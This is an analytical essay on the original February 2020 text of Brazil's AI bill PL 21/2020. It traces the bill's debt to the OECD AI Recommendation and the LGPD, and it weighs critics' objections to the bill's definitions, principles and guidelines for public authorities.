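# Eduardo Bismarck's original text of Brazil's AI bill, PL 21/2020

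## The bill of February 2020 and the reasons given for it

Eduardo Bismarck introduced PL 21/2020 (Projeto de Lei 21/2020), a Brazilian bill on artificial intelligence, in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, on 4 February 2020. He then represented the north-eastern state of Ceará for the Democratic Labour Party (PDT). In 16 articles he proposed principles for the use of AI, rights for the people it affects, duties for those who develop or operate it, and guidelines for government. He proposed no regulator or penalties. The Chamber passed a rewritten version on 29 September 2021 and sent it to the Senate, but it never became law. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Bill 21/2020 to House of Representatives* gives 10 December 2024 as the bill's end date, after another AI bill, PL 2338/2023, had displaced it.

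### Two texts under one number

Bismarck's bill was titled, in translation, "Establishes principles, rights and duties for the use of artificial intelligence in Brazil". *Nota técnica sobre o Projeto de Lei 21/2020*, a note by Salomão, Leme and colleagues from a research centre at the Fundação Getulio Vargas, maps the articles by subject. Article 1 sets the scope, article 2 gives the definitions, and article 3 covers how to interpret the law. Article 4 sets out the foundations (the values on which the use of AI in Brazil is to rest), article 5 the objectives, and article 6 the principles for responsible use. Articles 7 and 8 deal with the rights of interested parties (everyone involved in or affected by an AI system) and the defence of those rights in court. Article 9 sets out the duties of AI actors (the people, companies and public bodies that develop or operate a system). Articles 10 to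 15 concern federal, state and municipal authorities. Under article 16, the law would have taken effect 30 days after publication.

Many commentaries on "PL 21/2020" discuss the version that the Chamber approved in 2021, which kept the bill's number but changed its title and the wording and numbering of its articles. The new title, as translated in the Federal Senate's *Bill of Law No. 21, of 2020* (2020), begins "Establishes foundations, principles, and guidelines for artificial intelligence development and application in Brazil" and no longer mentions rights and duties. The quickest way to tell which version a commentary uses is to check where it locates the principles, which are in article 6 of the original text and article 5 of the approved text. *Regulação da inteligência artificial no Brasil* (Santos, 2022), a careful master's dissertation on the AI bills in Congress, mixes the two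 versions. It lists the bill under Bismarck's title but cites article 3 for its objectives, which is the 2021 numbering. A good source for the original wording is the annex to a technical note by Data Privacy Brasil (2021), a data protection organisation that set the 2020 articles beside its own proposed amendments.

### What Brazil already had

Brazil had no AI statute in February 2020, but some of its existing law was relevant to AI, most importantly the general data protection law of 2018 (LGPD). As Santos explains, article 20 lets people request a review of a decision that affects their interests if a company or public body made it solely by automated processing of personal data. On request, the data controller must explain the criteria and procedures behind the decision, subject to commercial and industrial secrecy. If the controller invokes secrecy, the national data protection authority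 may audit the processing for discrimination. The law does not use the term "artificial intelligence", and it does not cover AI systems that use no personal data.

Older law had also left a gap in the regulation of work. The 1988 Constitution promises workers "protection in the face of automation" but leaves the details to ordinary legislation. In *Projeto de Lei no 21/2020 e a regulação da inteligência artificial*, an article-by-article commentary on the original text, the labour judge Krost had that promise in mind when he compared Bismarck's objectives to a remake of a classic film.

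The federal government was holding a public consultation on a national AI strategy when Bismarck introduced his bill. The consultation ran from 12 December 2019 to 3 March 2020, and the government published the strategy in April 2021.

Senator Styvenson Valentim, of the party Podemos, had already introduced two AI bills before Bismarck's. PL 5.051/2019, introduced on 16 September 2019, set out principles for the use of AI, and PL 5.691/2019, introduced on 25 October, proposed a national AI policy. Almeida, Zaganelli and Gonçalves compared the three bills in *Inteligência artificial* (2020). They found that neither Senate bill defined artificial intelligence, and that PL 5.051/2019 had almost no rules for carrying out its principles. They judged Bismarck's bill the most coherent and complete because it defined what it meant to regulate and required AI actors to give information about how their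 systems work. But they were less satisfied with its rule that those actors answer for a system's decisions, which they thought might work less well as systems became more autonomous.

### The OECD Recommendation

The document that mattered most to Bismarck was the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, issued in May 2019 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body made up largely of wealthy countries. Santos calls it the first intergovernmental standard on AI and dates Brazil's signature to 21 May. Forty-two countries adhered at the outset. Brazil was not an OECD member but could adhere because the OECD had addressed the text to "Members and non-Members adhering to this Recommendation".

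The Recommendation contains five principles about AI and five policy recommendations to governments, such as funding research and preparing workers. It is not legally binding. A country that adheres to it makes a political commitment, which it can honour through a strategy, a funding programme or guidance to officials as well as through a statute. Bismarck proposed to write the OECD's principles into law.

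### The justification

A Brazilian bill comes with a *justificação*, the author's statement of reasons, which does not become law. Bismarck began his by claiming that AI is transforming societies, economic sectors and the world of work, and that its advance is inevitable. He wrote that this was why governmental and non-governmental forums in Brazil and abroad were debating AI, commissioning studies and attempting forecasts. He used "AI" to mean programs or machines that can do tasks that normally require human intelligence.

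This argument for legislation is incomplete. If AI will spread whatever Congress does, banning it is pointless, but a deputy could just as well conclude that Brazil should wait and see what other countries' laws achieve. The evidence is also thin. Vieira Filho (2023), in *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial*, a dissertation on how AI regulation reached the agenda of Congress, points out that Bismarck never specified which changes he expected in the labour market, either in general or in Brazil. The deputy Léo Moraes gave figures that a reader could dispute when he introduced a competing bill, PL 240/2020, a week after Bismarck's. He compared the US$1 million a year planned for a new AI centre at the University of São Paulo with US$973 million in the United States and £1 billion in Britain.

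Bismarck justified the bill partly by appealing to the OECD's AI principles. He noted that the organisation had announced them in the first half of 2019, that Brazil was among the 42 signatories, and that the document recommends that adherents promote and implement them. On this reasoning, Brazil had already chosen its principles and now had to put them into effect. He called them "ethical principles" for the responsible stewardship of AI, although the OECD's English phrase, "principles for responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI", does not include the word "ethical". His argument gives a good reason to act on the principles but a weaker one to do so through a statute, since the OECD Recommendation does not call for one and the government was already drafting a strategy.

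According to Krost's summary, Bismarck wanted the law to encourage human-centred AI aimed at innovation, productivity and sustainability, which would improve people's lives. He also hoped that AI would help government overcome bureaucratic obstacles and tight budgets and serve the public more efficiently. He treated these aims as compatible and did not say which should prevail when they conflict, for example when a cheaper automated service gives a citizen less chance to contest a decision. Krost thought the intentions fitted both the Constitution and what society wanted, but doubted whether the articles were adequate to achieve them.

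In the justification, Bismarck argued that as AI spreads, people will need to learn new skills for a changing labour market and their personal data will need protection. For the latter he pointed to Brazil's 2018 data protection law, the LGPD, so he meant to build on that law and leave it in place. He also acknowledged that AI has implications for human rights and privacy more generally.

The justification's most consequential statement, as reported by Salomão and colleagues, is that the principles, rights and duties are expressly mandatory. Bismarck linked this to the proper expansion of AI in Brazil, with particular attention to digital security and risk management. He departed here from the OECD's Recommendation, which calls for governments to promote good conduct, by seeking to place AI actors under a legal obligation. Salomão and colleagues agreed that the bill's articles made it more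 than advice, but objected that it contained no penalties.

### Bismarck's case for his bill in Congress

On 11 February 2020 the Chamber's leadership sent the bill to three committees: science and technology, labour and public administration, and constitution and justice. Within days Bismarck had filed two requests to add the committee on economic development, industry and commerce, but the leadership refused both. He evidently saw the bill as economic legislation too, which fits the weight he gave to innovation and productivity in the justification.

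In August 2020 the deputy Bosco Costa introduced PL 4120/2020, on the algorithms that digital platforms use to influence people's choices. Bismarck asked the same day for the Chamber to attach it to his own bill, so that the two would proceed together. He based the request on his definition of an AI system, which was broad enough to cover Costa's algorithms. He wrote that both bills were meant to make the use of computational tools that can learn, make predictions and take decisions in place of humans more transparent. This account of his purpose is narrower and more protective than the one in the justification. It was also convenient for him, because attachment kept his bill as the main one. The Chamber's leadership agreed to the request on 15 December.

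Bismarck himself linked the bill to international work on AI in a speech to the Chamber on 2 December 2020. Speaking by video link, he told colleagues that he was also attending, on a screen beside him, a meeting of an OECD parliamentary group on AI that brought together members of more than 50 parliaments. He said AI was the most important subject in technology and the most debated in the world. He mentioned that deputies had elected him president of a joint parliamentary front on AI, a cross-party caucus, and asked for a special committee on PL 21/2020 to be set up the following year. Vieira Filho reads the speech partly as self-advertisement, which seems fair, but it is also direct evidence that Bismarck was in contact with the OECD while he promoted the bill.

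### How far the OECD explains the bill

Vieira Filho goes further and treats international organisations, above all the OECD, as the cause of Congress's interest in regulating AI. He applied process tracing, which reconstructs a chain of causes from dated documents and interviews, to 15 AI-related bills from 2018 to 2022. In his account, the demands came from abroad and reached Congress through changes of government and organised lobbying by technology companies and civil society. Santos also traces the bills to Brazil's signature of the Recommendation.

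The chronology fits, since the bills devoted to regulating AI all date from after May 2019. Vieira Filho's strongest evidence is an October 2022 interview with a representative of an organisation he calls "Recife TI". The interviewee said that the OECD had told several countries, including Brazil, that they would have to produce a law on AI if they wanted a place in its councils, and that PL 21/2020 was the result. The passage of the Recommendation that Vieira Filho quotes as confirmation asks adherents to promote and implement the principles, but it does not mention passing a law or membership. The claim that Brazil needed a law to join therefore rests on one person's recollection.

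His own survey of the bills' sources complicates the story further. Six of the 15 cite no foreign or international document, including both of Valentim's Senate bills, the first two to propose general rules for AI in Brazil. Their citations therefore show no sign of the pressure that supposedly produced them. Valentim may still have had the OECD in mind, since the guidelines in PL 5.691/2019 include inclusive and sustainable growth, which is close to the OECD's language. The evidence is much stronger for Bismarck, who named the Recommendation and made Brazil's adherence to it one of his reasons. The OECD seems to have given him a justification and, as a comparison of the articles will show, a good deal of material. It is harder to know whether he would have introduced an AI bill without it.

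The bill's later progress owed more to the Chamber's procedures. Vieira Filho gives four reasons why it moved ahead of rival bills: it was the first of its kind in the Chamber, later bills were attached to it, a caucus close to technology companies backed it, and an urgency procedure shortened its route to a vote. The deputy Soraya Santos requested urgency on 26 May 2021 with the support of the leader of an 11-party bloc. Vieira Filho describes a centre-right coalition allied with the government of the day, though the leader of Bismarck's own party, the PDT, also signed. The Chamber approved the request before the science and technology committee held its first public hearing on the bill, on 8 July. At a second hearing, in August, the researcher Dora Kaufman criticised the haste, and Salomão and colleagues made the same complaint in their note. The committee held its last hearing on 31 August,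 and Luisa Canziani, the deputy reporting on the bill, issued her opinion the next day.

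## Definitions, foundations, objectives and principles, and what came from the OECD

Bismarck took most of the ideas in articles 2 to 6 from the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and in article 2 he often translated it almost phrase by phrase. He evidently modeled the legal wording on the LGPD, Brazil's data protection law (Câmara dos Deputados, *Lei nº 13.709, de 14 de agosto de 2018*, 2018). That law accounts for several features of the bill that look like his own additions to the OECD's principles.

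### The definitions in article 2

Article 2 defines six terms. The first, "AI system", fixes the reach of the whole bill.

| OECD, 2019 | Article 2, I, in translation |
|---|---|
| "a machine-based system that can" | "the system based on a computational process that can" |
| "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for a given set of objectives defined by man" |
| "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "make predictions and recommendations or take decisions" |
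| "influencing real or virtual environments" | "that influence real or virtual environments" |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | no equivalent |

The only real difference is that the bill omits the sentence on autonomy. Even without it, the definition covers both a program that makes suggestions to a doctor and one that acts unattended. But two sets of critics were concerned about autonomy, for opposite reasons. Krost objected to the words "take decisions" because he saw deciding as an act of will that belongs to natural persons, whom a tool can at most support. He worried that the wording might let people blame a system instead of a person. Almeida and colleagues worried that the bill took too little account of autonomous systems. Krost's fear seems misplaced, since the bill gives AI systems no legal status and article 9 holds AI actors responsible for their decisions.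 It is harder to say which of those actors should be responsible when none of them chose the outcome.

Salomão and colleagues considered the definitions too imprecise to give legal certainty. They argued that AI is a field of knowledge, not a product, so a law on the use of AI is rather like a law on the use of trigonometry. In their view, the rules should cover tools that apply trigonometry to make decisions by themselves. They also found "objectives defined by man" too vague and out of line with the technical literature. However, the European Commission's proposal of April 2021, which they quoted to show the value of a clear definition, contains practically the same phrase. The Commission added an annex of techniques, covering machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical methods.

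Bismarck's definition did not list AI techniques, so it could cover a good deal of ordinary software, such as a spreadsheet that forecasts sales. A list only partly solves this problem, because the Commission's includes statistical methods and would cover much of that software too. Salomão and colleagues drafted a replacement that defines AI as a system that uses "one or more" AI algorithms, mainly machine learning, but a court would have to work out what an AI algorithm is. The OECD revised its own definition in November 2023, removing "human-defined" and adding "content" to the possible outputs to cover generative AI.

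Three of the other definitions also follow the OECD closely:

- **Life cycle.** Bismarck kept the OECD's four phases: design, data and models; verification and validation; deployment; and operation and monitoring. He also kept the point that they need not happen in sequence, but not the OECD's remark that someone may decide to retire a system. Salomão and colleagues complained that he joined and separated phases in ways that do not match practice. They proposed 12 steps, from understanding the problem to monitoring the finished tool, though their list describes machine learning only.
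- **AI knowledge.** This means the skills and resources that people need to take part in the life cycle, such as data, code, algorithms and training programmes. Bismarck shortened the OECD's list of examples, leaving out models and know-how.
- **Interested parties.** These are the OECD's "stakeholders". In both texts they include the AI actors, so a rejected loan applicant and the engineer who built the scoring model are both interested parties.

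Bismarck departed further from the OECD on AI actors. The OECD defines them as those who play an active role in the AI system life cycle. Bismarck specified that they may be natural or legal persons, public or private, or entities without legal personality. He also divided them into development actors, who take part in any phase from planning to deployment, and operation actors, who take part in operation and monitoring.

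The LGPD has a similar pair of "processing agents", the controller and the operator, but divides them by authority. The controller makes the decisions about personal data, and the operator processes the data on the controller's behalf. Bismarck divided his actors by phase. If a hospital buys a diagnostic system, the company that designed it is a development actor and the hospital that runs it is an operation actor. If the hospital's own staff put the system into service, the hospital is also a development actor, because the bill counts deployment as part of development. The division matters because the bill ties several obligations to an actor's "functions", yet it does not identify who had the final say over the system. It is also very broad, since "all those who participate" in data collection could include a junior employee.

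The sixth term, the AI impact report, has no OECD counterpart. Bismarck adapted it from the LGPD's data protection impact report, which also combines a description with "measures, safeguards and mechanisms" for reducing risk. The OECD's fourth principle does call for managing risk at each phase of the life cycle, including risks to privacy and security. But Bismarck left out the LGPD's reference to risks to civil liberties and fundamental rights. Data Privacy Brasil proposed that the report expressly address fundamental rights, because AI can threaten freedom of religion, association and expression as well as privacy.

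### Interpretation, foundations and objectives

Article 3 would require anyone interpreting the law to consider its foundations, objectives and principles, as well as the importance of AI for innovation, greater competitiveness, sustainable and inclusive economic growth, and human and social development. Its opening words are almost the same as those of Article 6 of the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 law on internet use, which goes on to list the nature of the internet and its customs (Câmara dos Deputados, 2014).

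In a dispute over an ambiguous clause, a company could cite article 3 to support the reading that helps innovation, and a citizen could respond by citing the foundations, which include human rights. Article 3 therefore does not settle the dispute for either side. Krost took it to call for a weighing of means and ends, which is plausible. He also thought it implicitly identified prohibited uses, but that is a lot to infer from a list of considerations. Data Privacy Brasil wanted the article to mention fundamental rights expressly, so that nobody would have to rely on the foundations to invoke them.

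Article 4 sets out the five foundations:

1. technological development and innovation;
2. free enterprise and free competition;
3. respect for human rights and democratic values;
4. equality, non-discrimination, plurality and respect for labour rights;
5. privacy and data protection.

The last three correspond to the OECD's second principle. The OECD had already included "internationally recognised labour rights", so labour rights were not an addition by Bismarck, a deputy from a labour party. He dropped "internationally recognised", which makes it easier to read the phrase as covering all of Brazilian labour law.

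The first two foundations come from article 2 of the LGPD. Competition appears in the preamble of the OECD's text and in a recommendation that governments adapt their rules to encourage it, but not as a value on which the use of AI rests. Free enterprise does not appear in the OECD's text. The LGPD lists consumer protection alongside free enterprise and free competition, but Bismarck did not carry it over. Salomão and colleagues counted it among the bill's values, although it does not appear in articles 4 to 6 of the original text.

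Bismarck also omitted the LGPD's "informational self-determination", meaning people's control over information about themselves. Data Privacy Brasil wanted it in the bill and cited a Supreme Court case about telephone companies sharing customers' data with the national statistics agency. That case was from May 2020, three months after Bismarck introduced his text. The organisation's redraft also moved innovation and free enterprise to the end of the list, after the rights.

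Krost's main objection to article 4 was that its values conflict. He asked what respect for labour rights and free enterprise mean when the two are often opposed in real cases. Suppose a delivery company lets an algorithm set its couriers' routes, pay and dismissals. The company can appeal to free enterprise, in the second foundation, and the couriers to labour rights, in the fourth, and the article does not rank them. Krost accepted that a legislator might avoid detail to keep the law from becoming outdated, but he thought it would then need later regulation. Under the Constitution, only a law can oblige people to act, and he feared that a text this abstract would become a "programmatic" norm, one that states an aim but in practice obliges nobody.

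A partial answer to Krost is that Brazilian judges already face this conflict. Article 170 of the Constitution, one of the provisions he listed as a source for the foundations, bases the economic order on both human work and free enterprise. Bismarck's bill could have given judges more guidance than the Constitution does, but article 4 adds none.

Article 5 lists what the use of AI in Brazil should promote:

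1. research and development of ethical AI that is free of prejudice;
2. competitiveness, higher Brazilian productivity and better public services;
3. inclusive growth, the well-being of society and the reduction of social and regional inequalities;
4. measures to strengthen human capacity and prepare for changes in the labour market as AI is deployed;
5. international cooperation, through shared AI knowledge and global technical standards that let systems work together.

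Much of this repeats the OECD's recommendations to governments, which is why it reads more like a policy programme than a set of rules for companies. The fourth objective, for instance, is close to the title of one of those recommendations. The OECD also mentions productivity, but the emphasis on Brazilian competitiveness, better public services and regional inequality is Bismarck's own. The OECD's first principle refers to "economic, social, gender and other inequalities". Bismarck instead took the phrase "social and regional inequalities" from the Brazilian Constitution, where reducing them is one of the Republic's basic aims, and so lost the reference to gender.

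Data Privacy Brasil called the objectives "excessively economic". That is a little harsh, since only the second is mainly economic and the third includes well-being and inequality. Its criticism that the objectives should express a guarantee of fundamental rights was more justified, since none of the five does. The organisation's own draft had eight objectives, including human-centred use that secures equality, privacy, freedom and autonomy. It also wanted the list to include free enterprise, competition and consumer protection, because companies holding large amounts of data may restrict access to it and so keep new developers out.

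### The six principles of article 6

Article 6 has six principles where the OECD has five, because Bismarck made non-discrimination a principle of its own.

| Principle | Content | Closest OECD principle |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Seeking results that benefit people and the planet, in order to increase human capacities, reduce social inequalities and promote sustainable development | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being |
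| Human-centredness | Respect for human dignity, privacy, personal data protection and labour rights | Human-centred values and fairness |
| Non-discrimination | No use of systems for discriminatory, unlawful or abusive purposes | Human-centred values and fairness |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency about the use and working of systems; responsible disclosure of AI knowledge, subject to commercial and industrial secrets; making interested parties aware of their interactions with systems, including at work | Transparency and explainability |
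| Security | Technical and administrative measures, compatible with international standards, that allow systems to function, manage their risks and make processes and decisions traceable | Robustness, security and safety |
| Accountability | Demonstration by AI actors, according to their functions, that they comply with the rules on AI and have adopted effective measures for systems to work properly | Accountability |

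A final paragraph adds that the list does not exclude principles found in other Brazilian law or in treaties to which Brazil is a party.

The OECD wrote its principles mainly as sentences about what AI actors "should" do. Bismarck recast them as labels followed by short definitions, the format of article 6 of the LGPD, and reused some of that law's wording. His version is tidier, but only the accountability principle still names who must act.

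Bismarck's principles also omit parts of the OECD's. The OECD's second principle includes freedom, autonomy, fairness and social justice, and calls for safeguards such as "capacity for human determination". Bismarck's principle of human-centredness includes none of this, although Salomão and colleagues praised it as an indispensable ethical standard. Bismarck's security principle omits the OECD's requirement that systems pose no unreasonable safety risk, even under foreseeable misuse.

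The bill's non-discrimination principle differs from the LGPD's by a comma. The LGPD rules out processing for "discriminatory unlawful or abusive purposes", which suggests that some discriminatory purposes are lawful. The bill has a comma after "discriminatory", so it excludes discriminatory purposes whether or not they are also unlawful or abusive. It is hard to know whether Bismarck intended this.

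The non-discrimination principle concerns purposes, and a recruitment tool that rejects more black applicants because it learned from past hiring decisions may have no discriminatory purpose. The OECD lists bias among the risks that AI actors should manage throughout the life cycle, but Bismarck's security principle does not mention it. His first objective, AI "free of prejudice", favors avoiding such bias but does not forbid it. The Chamber reworded the non-discrimination principle in 2021.

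Bismarck added a limit on transparency to protect trade secrets. The OECD text has no such limit, and comes closest with a mention of intellectual property in its preamble. Bismarck took the limit from the LGPD's transparency principle, and his own drafting gave him a reason to include it. Where the OECD calls for "responsible disclosure regarding AI systems", he wrote of disclosing AI knowledge, a term he had defined to include data, code and algorithms. Read literally and without the limit, the principle would favour publishing source code. But a company will usually be the first to decide what counts as secret, and the bill has no equivalent of the audit that the LGPD allows when a controller invokes secrecy.

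### Who should be able to understand the explanation?

Salomão and colleagues asked whether AI actors would owe explanations to lay people or to experts. They noted that some models are too opaque for anyone to explain completely, and that some explanation techniques rely on complex equations ordinary users cannot follow. A full explanation may be of no use to those users anyway. They also asked whether a company could keep using techniques meant only for specialists, or would have to abandon them so that any citizen could understand.

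They also wanted the bill to distinguish interpretability from explainability. A model is interpretable to the extent that a human observer can understand it as it stands. Explainability comes from an interface or procedure that a system's makers add to clarify how it reached its result. A short list of rules for granting loans may be interpretable on its own, while a large neural network needs a separate method to show which factors weighed most in a given refusal.

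The distinction is useful, but the question about audiences has a simpler answer in the OECD's text, Bismarck's main source. The OECD wanted people adversely affected by a system to be able to challenge the outcome using "plain and easy-to-understand information" on the factors and logic behind it, which plainly means information for lay people. Article 6 omits this part of the OECD's principle, and the related right in article 7 refers to "clear and adequate" information, which leaves open for whom it must be adequate. Much of the uncertainty that Salomão and colleagues found therefore arose when Bismarck condensed the OECD's text. If he had kept its wording, developers would have known whom the explanation was for, although opaque models would have been no easier to explain.

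### Precaution, prevention and the level of detail

Data Privacy Brasil proposed three more principles, bringing the total to nine. One would have required the participation of diverse and affected groups in designing and adopting AI systems. Another, precaution, would have required AI actors to analyse possible harm through public deliberation before using a system. Their freedom to proceed would have narrowed as an uncertain risk became a threat to fundamental rights, and in the gravest cases they should not use the system at all. The third, prevention, would have applied once they had decided to go ahead, and called for continuing tests, audits and other measures to prevent damage.

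Prevention is easier to justify as an additional principle than precaution. The LGPD lists it between security and non-discrimination, and Bismarck adapted those two principles but left prevention out. He partly addressed it by including risk management under security and by requiring, in article 9, an assessment before deployment, but managing a system's risks is a weaker commitment than preventing harm to people. Data Privacy Brasil acknowledged that there is no consensus on the legal meaning of precaution, with more than 11 versions in circulation. Adding it without a precise test would have given the bill another open-ended value to weigh against innovation.

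More broadly, the organisation complained that Bismarck's bill had too many principles and too few rules. Salomão and colleagues also found the principles vague, and warned that Brazil might import other countries' ethical standards without considering its own culture. But they defended his decision not to go into detail on responsibility and accountability for AI, noting that no other country had a legislative proposal that did so in February 2020. The international models of the time were about as general as his text. The OECD had five principles, and the European Commission's expert group had published seven broad requirements for trustworthy AI in 2019. The Commission did not propose detailed legislation until April 2021.

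This is a fair defence of the missing rules on levels of risk, since Bismarck had no such rules to copy. It does not excuse the omission of prevention or of plain explanations, since both were in documents he was using. A statute also needed to be more specific than a recommendation that left governments to work out the details. Under Bismarck's bill, AI actors and judges would have had to do that work.

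## Guidelines for public authorities

In articles 10 to 15, Bismarck gave the Brazilian state two roles. It would promote AI through research funding, education and changes to the law, and it would use AI in its own administration. For the first role he drew on the OECD's recommendations to governments. He also copied several provisions from Brazil's internet law, the Marco Civil da Internet (Câmara dos Deputados, *Lei nº 12.965, de 23 de abril de 2014*, 2014). The OECD's recommendations do not cover the second role.

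### The six guidelines of article 10

Bismarck addressed these guidelines to every level of government.

| Guideline | Closest OECD recommendation | Closest text in the Marco Civil |
|---|---|---|
| I. Promote and encourage public and private investment in AI research and development | Investing in AI research and development | None |
| II. Promote a favourable environment for deploying AI systems, and review and adapt policies and laws to that end | Shaping an enabling policy environment for AI | None |
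| III. Promote interoperability between the AI systems that public authorities use, so that they can exchange information and work faster | None | Article 24, III |
| IV. Give preference to open and free technologies, standards and formats, in the public and private sectors | None | Article 24, V |
| V. Train people and prepare them for the restructuring of the labour market as AI is deployed | Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation | Article 24, VIII, on training in internet use |
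| VI. Establish participatory, transparent, collaborative and democratic governance, with government, business, civil society and academia taking part | None | Article 24, I, word for word |

One of the OECD's two other recommendations was to foster a "digital ecosystem", meaning the infrastructure that AI needs and ways to share data and knowledge safely. Article 10 has no equivalent provision. The other was international cooperation, which Bismarck placed among the objectives in article 5.

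Guidelines III, IV and VI have no real counterpart in the OECD's recommendations, though they share some vocabulary. The OECD called for open datasets, global technical standards and international initiatives that bring different sectors together, but it did not ask governments to connect their own systems, prefer open technology or share the governance of AI at home.

Bismarck also left out much of what the OECD attached to the other three guidelines. The OECD wanted research to cover the social, legal and ethical implications of AI as well as technical problems. It wanted governments to help "trustworthy" systems move from research into use, and suggested testing them first in controlled environments. Guideline II covers AI systems of any kind and does not mention testing. The OECD also called for a "fair transition" for workers, with support for people who lose their jobs, and for attention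 to workers' safety and the quality of jobs. Guideline V offers only training and preparation. It would encourage retraining for call-centre staff replaced by a chatbot, for example, but would give no direction on supporting them in the meantime.

The guidelines borrowed from the Marco Civil also have problems. Bismarck added "in the public sector and in the private" to the 2014 wording on open technology. A purchasing office can prefer a supplier that uses open formats, but article 10 gives officials no power to make a private company do the same. They could encourage it or attach conditions to grants and contracts. Data Privacy Brasil dropped the added words from its redraft. The version that the Chamber approved in 2021, as reproduced by Câmara dos Deputados (2023), omits the preference for open technology.

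Guideline III is more practical, since incompatible systems slow public services down. But connecting them makes it easier to pass people's data from one agency to another. The guideline mentions only the benefits, so limits on that sharing would have to come from the LGPD.

Article 10 also does not divide the work between levels of government. Krost concluded that, under the Constitution's general rules, all of them could act concurrently, but he recommended uniform national rules because AI crosses regional boundaries. The Chamber took this approach in 2021, when it reserved legislation on AI to the Union.

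### Education, studies and plans

Under article 14, the state's constitutional duty to provide education includes training, at every level of teaching, in the reliable and responsible use of AI systems as a tool for citizenship, scientific progress and technological development. Bismarck adapted this from article 26 of the Marco Civil, which covers the internet. He added a paragraph on innovative teaching methods and on rethinking teacher training so that teachers can cope with AI as a classroom tool.

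The article therefore assumes that AI will enter the classroom, but it sets no conditions for the systems that schools use on their pupils. A school could teach responsible use while relying on a program that grades essays unfairly. Data Privacy Brasil proposed that training also consider fairness, inclusion and whether outsiders can audit educational data and algorithms.

Article 15 tasks public authorities with drawing up and encouraging studies and plans, together with AI actors, civil society and business. The plans are meant to train people and to define good practice for ethical and responsible AI development. The nearest provision in the Marco Civil, article 28, is stricter and requires the state to produce studies periodically and to set targets, strategies, plans and timetables. Bismarck kept only the studies and plans. The other requirements would have made it much easier to tell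 whether a government was doing its job, and Data Privacy Brasil put them back in a new article. It also wanted the plans under article 15 to reduce inequalities of gender, race, income and region.

Krost noticed that article 15 leaves out academia, one of the four participants in article 10's shared governance, and called this an eloquent silence. The omission may be less deliberate than that phrase suggests, because a university that builds AI systems would still qualify as an AI actor. A university economist who studies automation would not qualify, although her expertise might be more useful for a plan to retrain workers.

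### Which provisions give officials something to do?

Salomão and colleagues argued that the bill imposes real duties on public authorities, and named three: facilitating the adoption of AI, providing strategic management and guidance on its use in the public sector, and drawing up the studies and plans of article 15. The bill's wording supports this reading. The verbs in article 12, "facilitará" and "promoverá", are in the future tense that Brazilian legislators use for commands, and "cabe ao Poder Público" in article 15 assigns a responsibility. Article 10, by contrast, only lists "guidelines" for government action.

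The tasks worded as mandatory vary in how specific they are. The clearest are the guidance under article 12 and the studies and plans under article 15, because anyone can check whether they exist. The next clearest is article 14, under which an education department would have to include some AI training in its teaching. The department could decide how much, and a single lesson might be enough.

In article 10, guideline IV gives a purchasing officer a usable rule for choosing between two similar bids, and guideline III specifies what a technical department should ask for when it orders a system. Guideline II calls for a review of existing law but does not identify which laws or who should review them. The guidelines on investment, training and shared governance give only a general direction. For example, a government could claim to have followed guideline I whether it spent a little or a great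 deal on research.

Even the clearer tasks have no deadline, and the bill assigns them to "public authorities" in general. If nobody issued guidance on the use of AI in the public sector, a federal ministry or a municipality could say that it had expected another authority to do so. In 2021 the Chamber partly fixed this by giving the job to the federal authorities.

### Shared governance without a seat for workers

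Krost, a labour judge, welcomed the four-part structure of guideline VI because it brings different views into the discussion. But he objected that it guarantees a place to those who contribute capital and knowledge, but not to the workers who produce and feel the effects. He also thought "civil society" was too vague to fill the gap, since those in charge could choose its representative by any criterion or none. He saw the omission of workers as a serious inconsistency in a bill that names labour rights among its foundations.

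Trade unions are part of civil society as ordinarily understood, so a government could invite them under guideline VI as written. But it could instead invite a consumer group and a digital rights organisation and claim to have complied. The bill therefore does not provide the guarantee Krost was asking for.

The sources strengthen his case. The OECD recommended "social dialogue" (talks between governments, employers and workers' representatives) as part of the transition to AI, and its own expert group included trade unions. Bismarck left social dialogue out of guideline V and took guideline VI from a law about the internet, where employment was not the main concern. He may well have inherited the omission without noticing it. If so, it would be easy to correct.

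### The proposal for a multi-sector council

Data Privacy Brasil objected to guideline VI for a different reason. It considered the wording too open because it did not specify the form or function of the "mechanisms". The organisation wanted a council with members from several sectors to support the enforcement of the law. Such a council would bring in expertise and democratic representation, and would help authorities in different sectors work together. Otherwise, a health regulator and a banking regulator might deal with similar AI systems in isolation.

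Precedents included Brazil's Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), which had long brought several sectors together, and the advisory council that the LGPD provided for to support the data protection authority. The sentence Bismarck copied from the Marco Civil meant more there, because the 2014 law names CGI.br and gives it a part in managing the internet's expansion and use. His bill applied the sentence to a field that had no comparable body, and did not propose one. Under guideline VI, a government could set up a permanent council, but it could also hold an occasional meeting or open a consultation website.

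Data Privacy Brasil deliberately left the exact model open. It listed the choices that a legislator would face:

- whether government and civil society should have equal numbers of members;
- how many sectors should have a place;
- whether non-government members should represent particular organisations, and whether they should be elected or appointed;
- whether the council should only advise or also take decisions.

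These decisions would determine how much influence a council had. They bear directly on Krost's complaint, which a reserved seat for unions would settle. The organisation was right that guideline VI needed more detail, but its annex of proposed amendments does not supply it. The annex contains no article creating a council. Its redraft repeats guideline VI almost unchanged, adding only that humans should remain at the centre of the technology, and a later article leaves implementation to the existing regulators.

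A council would also have had limited power. The organisation itself says that Brazilian councils generally make non-binding policy proposals and do not carry them out or monitor them. Such a council could have advised on how to apply the law, but it would not have made up for the bill's lack of a regulator.

### The same rules for the state as for companies

Under article 11, all levels of government, along with autonomous public agencies and foundations, "may act" as developers and operators of AI systems, subject to the same rules as private actors. The permission adds little, because article 2 already includes public bodies among the AI actors. The equal rules matter more, because they mean, at a minimum, that a public hospital would owe patients the same information about a diagnostic system as a private hospital would.

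Krost thought equal rules were a poor fit for the state. He compared article 11 to article 173 of the Constitution, which allows the state to engage directly in economic activity only for national security or an important collective interest, and then under the legal regime of private companies. He thought this implied competition between the state and business, whereas the bill's stated aims called for cooperation. He would have preferred to treat AI like health and education, as a matter of public interest that private parties may also provide within specific limits.

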